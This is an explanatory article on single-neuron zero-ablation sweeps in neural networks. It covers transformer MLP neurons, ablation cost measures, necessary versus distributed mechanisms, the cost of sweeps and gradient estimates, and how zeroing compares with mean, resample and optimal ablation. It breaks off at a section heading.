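# Single-neuron zero-ablation as a test for critical neurons

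## What are a neuron, an ablation and a distributed mechanism?

Single-neuron zero-ablation is an experiment on a trained neural network. The experimenter picks one neuron, forces its output to zero while the network processes an input, leaves everything else running, and measures how much worse the network does at some behaviour, such as completing a sentence correctly or recognising a handwritten digit. Repeating this for every neuron in a stated set is called a sweep. A sweep tests whether the behaviour depends on any one neuron.

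If the answer is yes, the experimenter has found a critical neuron, meaning one whose ablation alone breaks the behaviour, and knows where to start looking for an explanation. A no is harder to interpret, and people draw three different conclusions from it. The first, that no single neuron is necessary, is the one the sweep tests directly. The second, that many neurons take part, needs a further argument. The third is that some particular neuron with a low score does nothing, and the low score is weak evidence for that.

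The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field at length in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. Call this vector $h$. Every layer of the network has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites $h$. Each computes a new vector and adds it on, so that after layer $\ell$

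$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

At any depth, $h$ therefore equals the original token's vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which is why researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

The neurons are inside the MLP block. The block multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_1$, passes each of the resulting numbers through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$ to get back to a vector the size of $h$. A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle. Neuron $i$ has the activation

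$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_1$ and $b_i$ is a constant, the bias. What it adds to the residual stream is

$$a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) uses the name output vector for $v_i$. The output of the whole block is the sum of these terms over all its neurons, plus one constant vector. (Real models also rescale $h$ before the block uses it; the usual formulas leave this out.)

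Suppose $\sigma$ is the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $w_i \cdot h$ is 3.2 at some token and the bias is −1, the activation is 2.2 and the neuron adds $2.2\,v_i$ to the running sum. If $w_i \cdot h$ is 0.4 at the next token, adding the bias gives −0.6, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing. Training fixes $w_i$, $b_i$ and $v_i$, so afterwards the neuron's contribution varies from token to token only through the number $a_i$. This makes a neuron easy to remove, because setting $a_i$ to zero subtracts $a_i v_i$ from the running sum at that position. Every later layer then receives the altered sum.

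Many newer models use gated MLP blocks, in which the activation is a product of two terms that both depend on $h$. The definition still applies because the contribution is still an activation times a fixed vector, as *Weight Patching* (2026) writes it for one common gated design. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B is gated. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, count 86,016 neurons in six of its 32 layers, or 14,336 per layer, which implies nearly 459,000 in all.

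Researchers running older experiments on image networks often used the looser term "unit". In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use it for both single neurons and whole feature maps. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces across an image, so removing one removes many numbers at once.

### Measuring the damage

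To say that a behaviour suffers, one needs a scale. After the last layer, a language model turns the residual stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and that score is the token's logit; a standard function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares the whole distribution $P$ of the intact model with the distribution $Q$ after the ablation:

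$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly, and positive otherwise.

These scales can give quite different impressions of the same event. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and pretend that the vocabulary holds only "Rome" and "Paris". The intact model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8, and with some neuron ablated this falls to 0.6. Then:

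| Measure | Intact | Ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" | 1.39 | 0.41 | −0.98 |
| Loss, in nats | 0.22 | 0.51 | +0.29 |
| KL divergence from the intact model, in nats | 0 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Top answer correct? | yes | yes | none |

The ablation cost is the drop in performance, or the rise in loss, when the neuron is ablated. The experimenter chooses the measure, so a cost of 0.1 means little unless the measure is stated. The sign can also depend on the measure. Some components make a model worse at a task, so removing one lowers the loss and gives a negative ablation cost. The KL divergence still rises, because it measures any change in the output, good or bad.

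### Ablation as a lesion experiment

The word "ablation" comes from medicine and neuroscience. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) describes it as the selective removal or destruction of tissue to learn what that tissue does, and traces its use in research back more than two hundred years. If a patient loses an ability after damage to a brain region, the ability presumably depended on that region. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applies this reasoning to image classifiers by damaging parts of them and observing which abilities they lose.

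In machine learning, "ablation study" also often means retraining a system without some part of its design to see whether that part helps. Zero-ablation involves no retraining. Morcos and colleagues stress that it changes activations and leaves the weights alone.

Ablating one neuron at a time is hard in a living brain. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) attributed the difficulty to technical constraints, though they thought that methods for controlling individual cells with light might change this. In an artificial network, the experimenter can read every weight, record every activation on any input, and change only the intended value. The ablation is also reversible. Each run starts from the undamaged network, so the experimenter can test the same sentence with and without each of hundreds of thousands of neurons in turn, which would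 be impossible in an animal.

The analogy is looser than it sounds, because a lesion is permanent and a brain has weeks or months to adjust to it. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated neural circuits, points to a literature on cortical networks in which the effect of an acute manipulation is explicitly not the same as the effect of losing the cells. Zero-ablation resembles the acute manipulation. It gives the cost of being without the neuron now, in a network whose weights grew up around it, and this may differ from the cost after a period of relearning. (The 2019 work on image classifiers looked at relearning separately, by training the damaged networks further.)

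### Necessary, sufficient and contributing

A critical neuron may be important in at least three ways, and an experiment that detects one kind of importance can miss the others.

A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone. It contributes if what it adds to the residual stream affects the behaviour, even if the effect is small or appears only when other neurons are removed. Any neuron that is necessary or sufficient also contributes, but a contributing neuron need not be either. Heimersheim and Nanda note that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

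They use a made-up circuit to show the differences. A small model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", then a single neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The neuron is necessary because nothing else raises that logit. It is also sufficient in the sense that if we run the model on two random words and set this neuron's activation to its value on "Nobel Peace", the model answers "Prize". The attention head is necessary too, but restoring it alone doesn't make the model answer "Prize", because the neuron responds only when the word "Peace" is also present.

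If the neuron has a twin with the same weights, and either can raise the logit far enough to win, each is still sufficient but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other in place. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs such cases, in which restoring any single component brings a behaviour back but removing any one does not destroy it. If a hundred weak neurons replace the original instead, each adding 0.1 logits to make a total lead of 10, removing one leaves a lead of 9.9. All hundred contribute, but none is necessary or sufficient.

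Real networks supply examples as well, although the edges are less clean:

- Necessary: in a group of Llama neurons that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one member raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, Shilov and colleagues report.
- Sufficient, or nearly so: in a group of six that favours words beginning with a vowel after "an", one neuron on its own recovers most of the group's effect, although the other five manage almost as well without it.
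- Contributing: a neuron that adds a little to the logit of the right answer, alongside many others that do the same.

The first two results need a qualification. Shilov and colleagues study members of a group after zeroing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, so the copying neuron is necessary in that reduced network, but the full network might have been able to compensate for its loss. The vowel neuron did not work entirely on its own, since the attention blocks and all the remaining layers were still active. Claims of sufficiency always assume that some other components are working, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that claims of necessity must specify what stays fixed when a component is removed.

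Necessity also depends on the set of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution", since another part of the network might compensate on other inputs. "Breaks" also needs a numerical definition. When Shilov and colleagues test whole groups, they call a group necessary on a prompt if ablating it produces a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Whoever runs a sweep must likewise choose how large an ablation's effect has to be for a neuron to count as critical.

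### Distributed mechanisms

Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organisation of activations and of the operations on them that together produce a behaviour. A mechanism is distributed at the single-neuron level if it depends on a group of neurons but not on any one of them. Ablating any one of these neurons leaves the behaviour intact, but ablating enough of them together breaks it.

A single-neuron sweep tests only one of the two parts of this definition. It can show that the behaviour survives removing each neuron separately, but we need other evidence to show that removing some group of neurons together would break it.

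Both altered versions of the "Nobel Peace" circuit satisfy the definition. One has a hundred weak neurons whose small contributions add up, and the other has two interchangeable neurons, each able to do the whole job. A sweep may show little damage in both cases, because it ablates only one neuron at a time. Ablating more of the weak neurons together steadily increases the damage, while ablating the twins does none until both are gone, when the behaviour fails completely. The six vowel neurons look like a mixture of the two types, with members of unequal strength that can partly stand in for each other.

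A distributed mechanism is different from a "distributed representation", which is an older and more common term. Barez and colleagues cite work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors discussed how a network can spread its representation of a concept over several units. That term is about what the activations encode, while a distributed mechanism is about what the output depends on. A model can have one without the other. For example, one might be able to read the concept "plural" from a thousand neurons in a model whose choice of verb depends on just one of them.

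A distributed mechanism can also be small. The six vowel neurons make up one in every 14,336 MLP neurons in their layers, which by most standards is very localised. The mechanism still counts as distributed at the single-neuron level because it keeps working after the loss of any one neuron. A mechanism of two neurons would also count if it kept working after the loss of either one.

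## How is a single-neuron zero-ablation sweep run?

A sweep is a loop of a few lines of code. Most of the judgement goes into the choices made before running it, and each of these can change which neurons look critical.

### The behaviour and the inputs

The behaviour must be specific enough for a program to score. A program can check whether the model gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in", whereas "knows geography" is too vague. The experimenter chooses one measure of the behaviour and uses it for the whole sweep. Accuracy did not reveal the damage in the Colosseum example, and it is also coarse, because on 200 test inputs it can change only in steps of half a percentage point.

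Choosing the inputs is harder. The same problem arises when reading neurons' activations rather than ablating them, and *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes two usual ways to collect prompts for that work. One is to write a template by hand, such as "The [landmark] is in". This fixes nearly everything about the prompt, so the results may not carry over to other phrasings. The other is to use passages of real text. These vary a great deal, but in ways that nobody has controlled or listed, and they may overlap with the training data.

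Wilam's own solution is to generate the prompts. He lists the factors that can vary around the thing being studied (for computer code these include names, nesting and length), measures how often each value occurs in a reference collection, draws prompts at those rates and logs every draw. He then draws a second set the same way. The disagreement between the two sets shows how much of a result depends on the particular surroundings drawn. An experimenter could do the same with a sweep. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 nats on one set of prompts and 0.02 on another set from the same source, neither number is reliable.

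Experimenters often drop the inputs that the intact network gets wrong, because an ablation cannot break a behaviour the network doesn't have. The baseline accuracy is then 100% by construction, so no ablation can raise it, and a neuron that normally hurts performance looks the same as one that does nothing.

### Where the zero goes

Once the inputs are fixed, the experimenter runs each one through the intact network and records the measure as the baseline. The experimenter then chooses the site, the exact place in the computation where the value will be set to zero.

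For an MLP neuron the site is the activation $a_i$, after the nonlinearity and before the matrix $W_2$ (often called the down-projection). A zero placed earlier can have a different effect. If the experimenter replaces $w_i \cdot h$ with zero instead, the neuron still outputs $\sigma(b_i)$, which is 1 for a ReLU neuron with a bias of 1. In a gated MLP the activation is a product of two branches,

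$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h),$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's rows in the "gate" and "up" matrices. The zero replaces the product. If the gate branch gives 1.5 and the up branch gives −2, the activation is −3, and ablation changes it from −3 to 0.

The same loop would work at other sites. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) treats the ablated component as anything from a single neuron or direction to an attention head or a whole layer. One practical reason to choose neurons is that they are already part of the model. Learned alternatives require training another model on the activations, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that they take a lot of compute to apply throughout a model's training. It argues for getting as much as possible out of neurons first, although neurons tend to be harder to interpret.

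A neuron also has a separate activation at each token position, so the experimenter must decide where to ablate it. Zeroing it at every position has the same effect on the output as deleting its output vector $v_i$ from the weights. Zeroing it only at the last position is a narrower test. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "Colosseum", and an attention head might later copy the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating only the last position would miss this neuron's effect. Ablating all positions is therefore the safer default when testing whether any neuron is critical.

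If a behaviour spans several generated tokens, the experimenter must also decide whether to keep the neuron at zero during generation. Programs for running language models usually store intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them. candle-mi, an open-source interpretability library written in Rust, instead recomputes the whole sequence for each new token, so an intervention acts on the full context every time. This is slower, but it makes clear which positions the intervention reached.

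### The loop and the cost

Interpretability libraries let the experimenter attach a small function, called a hook, to a named place in the computation. The hook can read the values that pass through that place or replace them. A sweep needs a hook that replaces one number with zero:

```
for x in inputs:
    baseline[x] = measure(run(model, x))

for i in neurons:
    for x in inputs:
        attach hook: set activation i to 0 at the chosen positions
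        ablated = measure(run(model, x))
        remove hook
        cost[i, x] = baseline[x] - ablated    # for a loss: ablated - baseline[x]
    mean_cost[i] = average of cost[i, x] over all x

sort neurons by mean_cost, largest first
```

Removing the hook restores the network. In symbols, if $M(x)$ is the intact network's performance on input $x$ and $M_{-i}(x)$ is its performance with neuron $i$ at zero, the ablation cost on that input is

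$$c_i(x) = M(x) - M_{-i}(x),$$

and the average over $n$ inputs is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c_i(x).$$

For a loss $L$, the order of subtraction is reversed, $c_i(x) = L_{-i}(x) - L(x)$, so a positive $c_i(x)$ still means that ablating the neuron made performance worse. Li and Janson call the average of this difference the ablation loss gap, which is the expected loss without the component minus the expected loss with it.

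The separate $c_i(x)$ values are worth keeping as well as the average. A neuron with a $c_i(x)$ of 2 nats on one input in a hundred and 0 on the others has an average of 0.02 nats, the same as a neuron with a $c_i(x)$ of 0.02 nats on every input.

Some experimenters divide the drop in performance by the baseline. Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes standards for claims about circuits, defines necessity as this share of the original performance that the ablation removes. Its standards also include a comparison with random components of the same size. A full sweep already provides this comparison, since every other neuron is a component of the same size. Dividing by the baseline helps when baselines differ between behaviours, but it works badly when the baseline is near zero. A drop of 0.5 is a fifth of a baseline logit difference of 2.5, but five times a baseline of 0.1.

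Two quick tests catch most mistakes in the code. A hook that ablates nothing should leave the network's output unchanged. Ablating every neuron should give an output of exactly zero if the network has no biases and no path that bypasses its neurons. The automated tests in candle-mi include both.

### A three-neuron example

Take a classifier with two classes and three neurons. Its output is a single logit, the sum of each activation times that neuron's output weight. A positive logit means class A and a negative one means class B. On one input, whose correct class is A, the activations are 2, 1 and 0 and the output weights are 1, 0.5 and 3. The logit is therefore

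$$2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 3 = 2.5 .$$

For a logit $z$, the network gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. The intact loss is 0.079 nats. The sweep takes three more runs:

| Neuron | Activation | Output weight | Logit after ablation | Drop in logit | Rise in loss (nats) | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.395 | A |
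| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.048 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | A |

When the sweep measures accuracy, ablating any one of the three neurons has no effect, so the sweep finds no critical neuron. When it measures the logit, neuron 1 accounts for 80% of the total effect. Neuron 1 also has the largest effect on the loss, about eight times that of neuron 2, compared with four times for the logit. The gap is wider for the loss because the loss curve is nearly flat when the network is confident and gets steeper as confidence falls.

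Neuron 3 has the largest output weight of the three, but ablating it doesn't change the logit on this input because its activation is already 0. On another input, where its activation is 1, ablating it would lower the logit by 3. An experimenter who tested only the first input couldn't learn this from the ablation results.

### Counting the runs

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A sweep of $N$ neurons over $n$ inputs takes $n$ passes for the baseline and $N \times n$ passes with one neuron ablated in each, or $n(N+1)$ in total.

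Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small language model by current standards, has 239,616 MLP neurons in 26 layers, according to the exploratory post *Do we need sparsity afterall?*. A sweep over 100 prompts would take about 24 million forward passes. The same sweep on Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly 459,000 neurons, would take about 46 million.

According to the candle-mi documentation, running one short prompt through Llama 3.2 1B on a consumer graphics card takes about 112 milliseconds, including some extra analysis. The model has 131,072 MLP neurons, so at this speed a sweep over a single prompt would take around four hours, and one over 100 prompts about 17 days.

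There are a few ways to reduce this without changing the results:

- Run many prompts, or many ablated copies of one prompt, side by side. The amount of arithmetic stays the same but the hardware gets through it faster.
- Start each ablated run at the layer that contains the neuron. Earlier layers are unaffected, so their stored results still hold. Averaged over every layer of Gemma-2-2B, this saves about half the work.
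- Skip any neuron whose activation is exactly zero at every chosen position of an input, since its cost there must be zero. This helps with ReLU networks. The smoother functions in most newer models rarely output an exact zero.

The experimenter can also sweep fewer layers, but a sweep of six layers can rule out critical neurons only in those six.

### Estimating costs from gradients

A much cheaper option is to estimate every cost at once. The gradient $\partial M/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation $a_i$ changes slightly. If the measure followed a straight line all the way from the current activation down to zero, the total drop would be the slope times the distance:

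$$\hat{c}_i(x) = a_i \,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i} .$$

When the ablation covers several token positions, the estimate is the sum of this product over them. For a loss, the sign flips.

This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. One forward pass gives all the activations, and one backward pass (how gradients are computed in training) gives all the slopes. For 100 prompts on Gemma-2-2B, this takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes instead of 24 million forward passes.

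In the three-neuron example, the estimate is exact for the logit, because the logit is a linear function of the activations, but it is not exact for the loss. The slope of the loss at a logit of 2.5 is −0.076, which gives estimated increases in loss of 0.152, 0.038 and 0 for the three neurons, against true increases of 0.395, 0.048 and 0. The estimates rank the neurons correctly, but the estimate for neuron 1 is less than half the true value. It is therefore safer to take gradients of the logit than of the loss where either would serve.

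In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations in which the estimate can miss important components of language models.

The first involves attention. An attention head divides its weight between earlier tokens using a softmax, which becomes almost flat when one token's score is far above the rest. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 10, and one neuron in an earlier layer supplies 9 of those 10 points. The preferred token gets 99.995% of the weight. The slope there is tiny, so the estimated drop from ablating the neuron is only 0.04 percentage points. The actual drop is about 27 percentage points, to 73%.

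The second is cancellation. A neuron can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. If the direct effect is 3 logits and the estimated indirect effect is −3, the estimated total is zero. But if the true indirect effect is −2, ablating the neuron lowers the output logit by 1.

AtP\* repairs the method in two ways. It recalculates the softmax exactly, instead of relying on the slope, for the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. To reduce cancellation, it also repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that opposite effects are less likely to cancel every time. Only the second repair does much for a sweep of MLP neurons, since the first applies to queries and keys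 themselves, but it requires more backward passes. Kramár and colleagues also show how to use true ablations on samples of the components with low estimates to bound the probability that important ones remain undetected.

Estimated effects can also be too large. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that activation difference times gradient works well for picking candidate neurons in Gemma-2-2B but overpredicts their effects at larger scales. The post attributes this to normalisation and interactions later in the network.

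Overestimates are a small problem because the experimenter can rule out false alarms by running the true ablation on the top few hundred candidates. Underestimates are worse, particularly for a claim that no neuron is critical, because the only critical neuron might have an estimate near zero and never be ablated. Supporting that claim requires either true ablations of every neuron or a sample of true ablations large enough to limit what the estimates could have missed.

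### A complete sweep of a tiny network

Estimates are unnecessary in very small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The family ARC has studied longest is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and keep a short list of activations, the hidden state, between steps. With $h_t$ as the hidden state and $x_t$ as the next number, the rule is

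$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_n ,$$

starting from $h_0 = 0$. Each entry of the hidden state is one neuron. The smallest network in the family that ARC discusses has two neurons and makes about one error in 13,000. One with four neurons is right 98.5% of the time on sequences of three numbers, and one with sixteen neurons is right 95.3% of the time on sequences of ten.

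candle-mi includes a module that sweeps these recurrent networks. It measures the intact accuracy, then goes through the neurons one at a time, and forces the chosen neuron to zero after the ReLU at every time step. The zero therefore affects both the next hidden state and the final output. The module then records the accuracy with the neuron ablated and the change from the baseline, and sorts the neurons with the most damaging ablation first. It subtracts in the opposite order from the formula above, so a negative number means damage.

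The module's documentation says its purpose is to identify which neurons are critical and which are functionally redundant, but the code only returns the sorted list, without labels, and leaves the user to choose the cut-off. The accompanying documentation reports that candle-mi successfully loaded all 6,960 AlgZoo files it tried and that its outputs agree with a reference implementation, but it gives no ablation results. ARC's own analysis is based on the weights and doesn't include a sweep.

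One can work out a sweep by hand for the simplest case. ARC gives weights for a two-neuron network that is always right on sequences of two numbers:

$$W^{hi} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{oh} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After both steps, the first neuron holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and the second holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$, so only one of them is active at a time. The network answers "first position" when the first neuron is active, which is correct because $x_0$ is then the smaller number, and "second position" when the second neuron is active.

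When the second neuron is ablated at both steps, the network always outputs "first position". The first neuron can only favour that answer, and when its activation is zero, both logits are zero and the code breaks the tie in favour of the first position. On random numbers from a standard normal distribution, accuracy falls to 50%, a drop of 0.5.

Ablating the first neuron instead leaves the second with a final activation of $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0))$, which is positive only when $x_1$ is negative and smaller than $x_0$. In all other cases the outputs tie, and the network outputs "first position". This is wrong only when $x_0 > x_1 > 0$, which happens one time in eight, so accuracy drops by 0.125 to 87.5%.

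So ablating one neuron lowers accuracy four times as much as ablating its mirror image, and a threshold of 0.2 would make only the first neuron critical. The difference comes entirely from the rule for ties. If the code broke ties at random, ablating either neuron would lower accuracy by 0.3125 on average. Measuring loss instead would also give the two neurons equal scores, because a tie then counts as a probability of one half for each answer.

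Knowing the effect of ablating every neuron may explain little about how a network works, as the sixteen-neuron network shows. Sweeping it over 10,000 sequences takes 170,000 very small forward passes, a trivial amount of computing. ARC has worked out from the weights roughly what five of the sixteen neurons compute. One, for instance, approximately tracks the largest of the numbers before the most recent one, or zero if they are all negative. But ARC does not consider the network understood, since it cannot yet deduce the 95.3% accuracy from the network's structure as efficiently as by testing random inputs. The sweep would help to show which neurons to study first, but would not supply that deduction.

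### What to report

The same network can produce different lists of critical neurons under different choices, so a reader needs to know what the choices were. A report of a sweep should give:

- The site, including how the experimenter treated gated MLPs, and the fact that the replacement value was zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compare zero with other values, and Mechanistic Validity treats the method of ablation as part of the claim.
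- The token positions or time steps at which the neuron was zero.
- The inputs: how many, where they came from, and which ones the experimenter dropped.
- The measure, with its baseline value, its sign convention and any rule for ties.
- The neurons covered, and whether each cost comes from a true ablation or a gradient estimate.
- The threshold, and whether the experimenter chose it before seeing the costs.

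For the two-neuron network above, this description would take a few lines. The sweep sets each neuron's activation to zero after the ReLU at both time steps, using pairs of standard normal numbers as inputs. It measures accuracy against a baseline of 100%, with ties going to the first position. It covers both neurons, uses true ablations, and applies a threshold of 0.2. Anyone with the weights could use this description to reproduce the lopsided result and find its cause.

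Wilam argues that a reading of a neuron counts as a measurement only if it comes with an estimate of how much it would vary on a new sample of inputs, and that comparisons between versions of a model also need the smallest change the method can detect. For a sweep, the simplest way to estimate this variation is to repeat the sweep on a second set of inputs and report how much the measured effect of ablating each neuron changes.

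## What does setting an activation to zero remove?

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes both the constant part of its output and any information it carries about the particular input. The measured effect of the ablation combines the two in one number. For example, a neuron that outputs exactly 5 on every input carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero can ruin the network's output, because the later layers were trained with that 5 always present and their biases compensate for it.

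### The average and the variation

Let $\mu$ be the neuron's average activation over some reference set of inputs, and let $w$ be the weight with which a later part of the network reads it. On any one input the neuron contributes

$$w\,a = w\,\mu + w\,(a - \mu).$$

The neuron's contribution $a v_i$ is the sum of a constant term, $\mu v_i$, and a term $(a - \mu) v_i$ that varies with the input and averages to zero over the reference set. Zero-ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation, which replaces $a$ with $\mu$, removes only the second. Mean ablation at every position is equivalent to deleting the neuron's output vector $v_i$ and adding $\mu v_i$ to the constant vector that the MLP block already contributes.

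For a neuron with $w = 1$, an average activation of $\mu = 5$ and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $\sigma = 0.5$, mean ablation changes what the later part receives by about 0.5. Zeroing changes it by about 5, or ten standard deviations, which probably takes it to a level that never occurred in training. The mean squared change from zeroing is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2 = 25.25$, and the average accounts for 25 of that, or 99%.

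A neuron that outputs 0 on 99 inputs in 100 and 4 on the remaining one has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. Zeroing it causes a mean squared change of 0.16, and the squared mean accounts for only 1% of that. Zero and mean ablation are therefore nearly the same for this neuron. They differ slightly on the 99 inputs, where mean ablation raises the output to 0.04 and zeroing leaves it unchanged.

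The split depends on the reference set. Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on prompts about Italian landmarks and 0 on prompts about landmarks elsewhere. If the reference set covers landmarks in many countries, mean ablation removes the difference between Italy and other countries. If every prompt in the set is about Italy, the mean is about 5, and mean ablation preserves the signal for Italy. The constant term in the formula therefore contains no information about differences within the reference set, but it can contain information about what those prompts have in common.

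### Four other replacement values

Zero and the mean are two of the values in common use. Each choice answers a slightly different question about the neuron:

- Zero-ablation asks what happens if the neuron contributes nothing, with no correction anywhere else.
- Mean ablation asks how much the neuron's variation over the reference set matters.
- Resample ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on another input, drawn at random from the same set. It asks what happens if the neuron's output is realistic but unrelated to the current input.
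- Counterfactual ablation takes the activation from a paired input that differs in one relevant respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" for "The Colosseum is in". It asks whether the neuron carries that particular difference.
- Optimal ablation replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least harm. It asks how well the network could do with the neuron stuck at one value.

The last comes from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. If $M_a(X)$ is the network's output on input $X$ with the neuron held at $a$, and $M(X)$ is the intact output, the constant is

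$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, L\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs for the task and $L$ is the loss. The loss here compares the ablated network with the intact network's own predictions. Many studies compare it with the correct answers instead, and the definition works equally well that way.

A very small classifier shows how far apart the five can be. Its logit is $a - 5$, and a positive logit means class A. The neuron outputs 5.5 when A is correct and 4.5 when B is correct, and the two classes are equally common, so its average is 5 and its standard deviation 0.5, as in the first example. The intact classifier is always right and has a loss of 0.474 nats. Counting a tie as half right, the five ablations give:

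| Method | Value put in place of the activation | Accuracy | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 2.03 |
| Mean | 5 | 50% | 0.22 |
| Resample | 4.5 or 5.5 at random | 50% | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual | the value for the other class | 0% | 0.50 |
| Optimal | 5 | 50% | 0.22 |

Zero and mean ablation both remove all the information the neuron carries about the class, but zero ablation raises the loss nine times as much. Setting the neuron to zero makes the logit −5, so the classifier assigns class B a probability of 99.3% on every input. Setting it to its mean of 5 makes the logit zero, so the classifier assigns each class a probability of 50%. Of the five methods, only counterfactual ablation pushes accuracy below chance, because it supplies evidence for the wrong answer.

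Optimal ablation never gives a higher expected loss than zero, mean or resample ablation. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss with the neuron held at $a$. Zero-ablation gives $g(0)$, mean ablation gives $g(\mu)$, and resample ablation gives an average of $g$ over the values the neuron takes. Optimal ablation gives the minimum of $g$, which is no greater than any single value of $g$ or any average of its values. This argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement value depends on the input and so may carry information about it.

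### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson use this inequality to divide the harm from an ablation into two parts, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the harm from losing the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement value indicates instead. A replacement can make the network treat the input as a different one, as zero does in the classifier when it indicates class B. It can also conflict with the network's other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. All constants delete the same information, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

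They measured this excess in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, ablation with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero-ablation, 33.0% as much as mean-ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from a typical zero-ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Zero-ablation's ranking of components also agreed less with that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

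These figures are a serious reason for caution about zeroing large components, but they are less informative about single neurons. An MLP block in GPT-2-small adds a vector to the residual stream, and setting that vector to zero removes the average contributions of thousands of neurons at once. A single neuron contributes a small part of that vector.

Optimal ablation can also make a component look dispensable if the constant is fitted to a narrow set of inputs. Suppose B is the correct answer to every test input. The best constant for the neuron in the classifier is then a very low one, which makes the answer B every time. Optimal ablation therefore does not increase the loss on this set when the loss uses the correct answers, even though the neuron is all that distinguishes A from B. Li and Janson acknowledge the related limit that every possible constant may convey some information to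 the network, in which case some spoofing remains.

### Comparisons in trained networks

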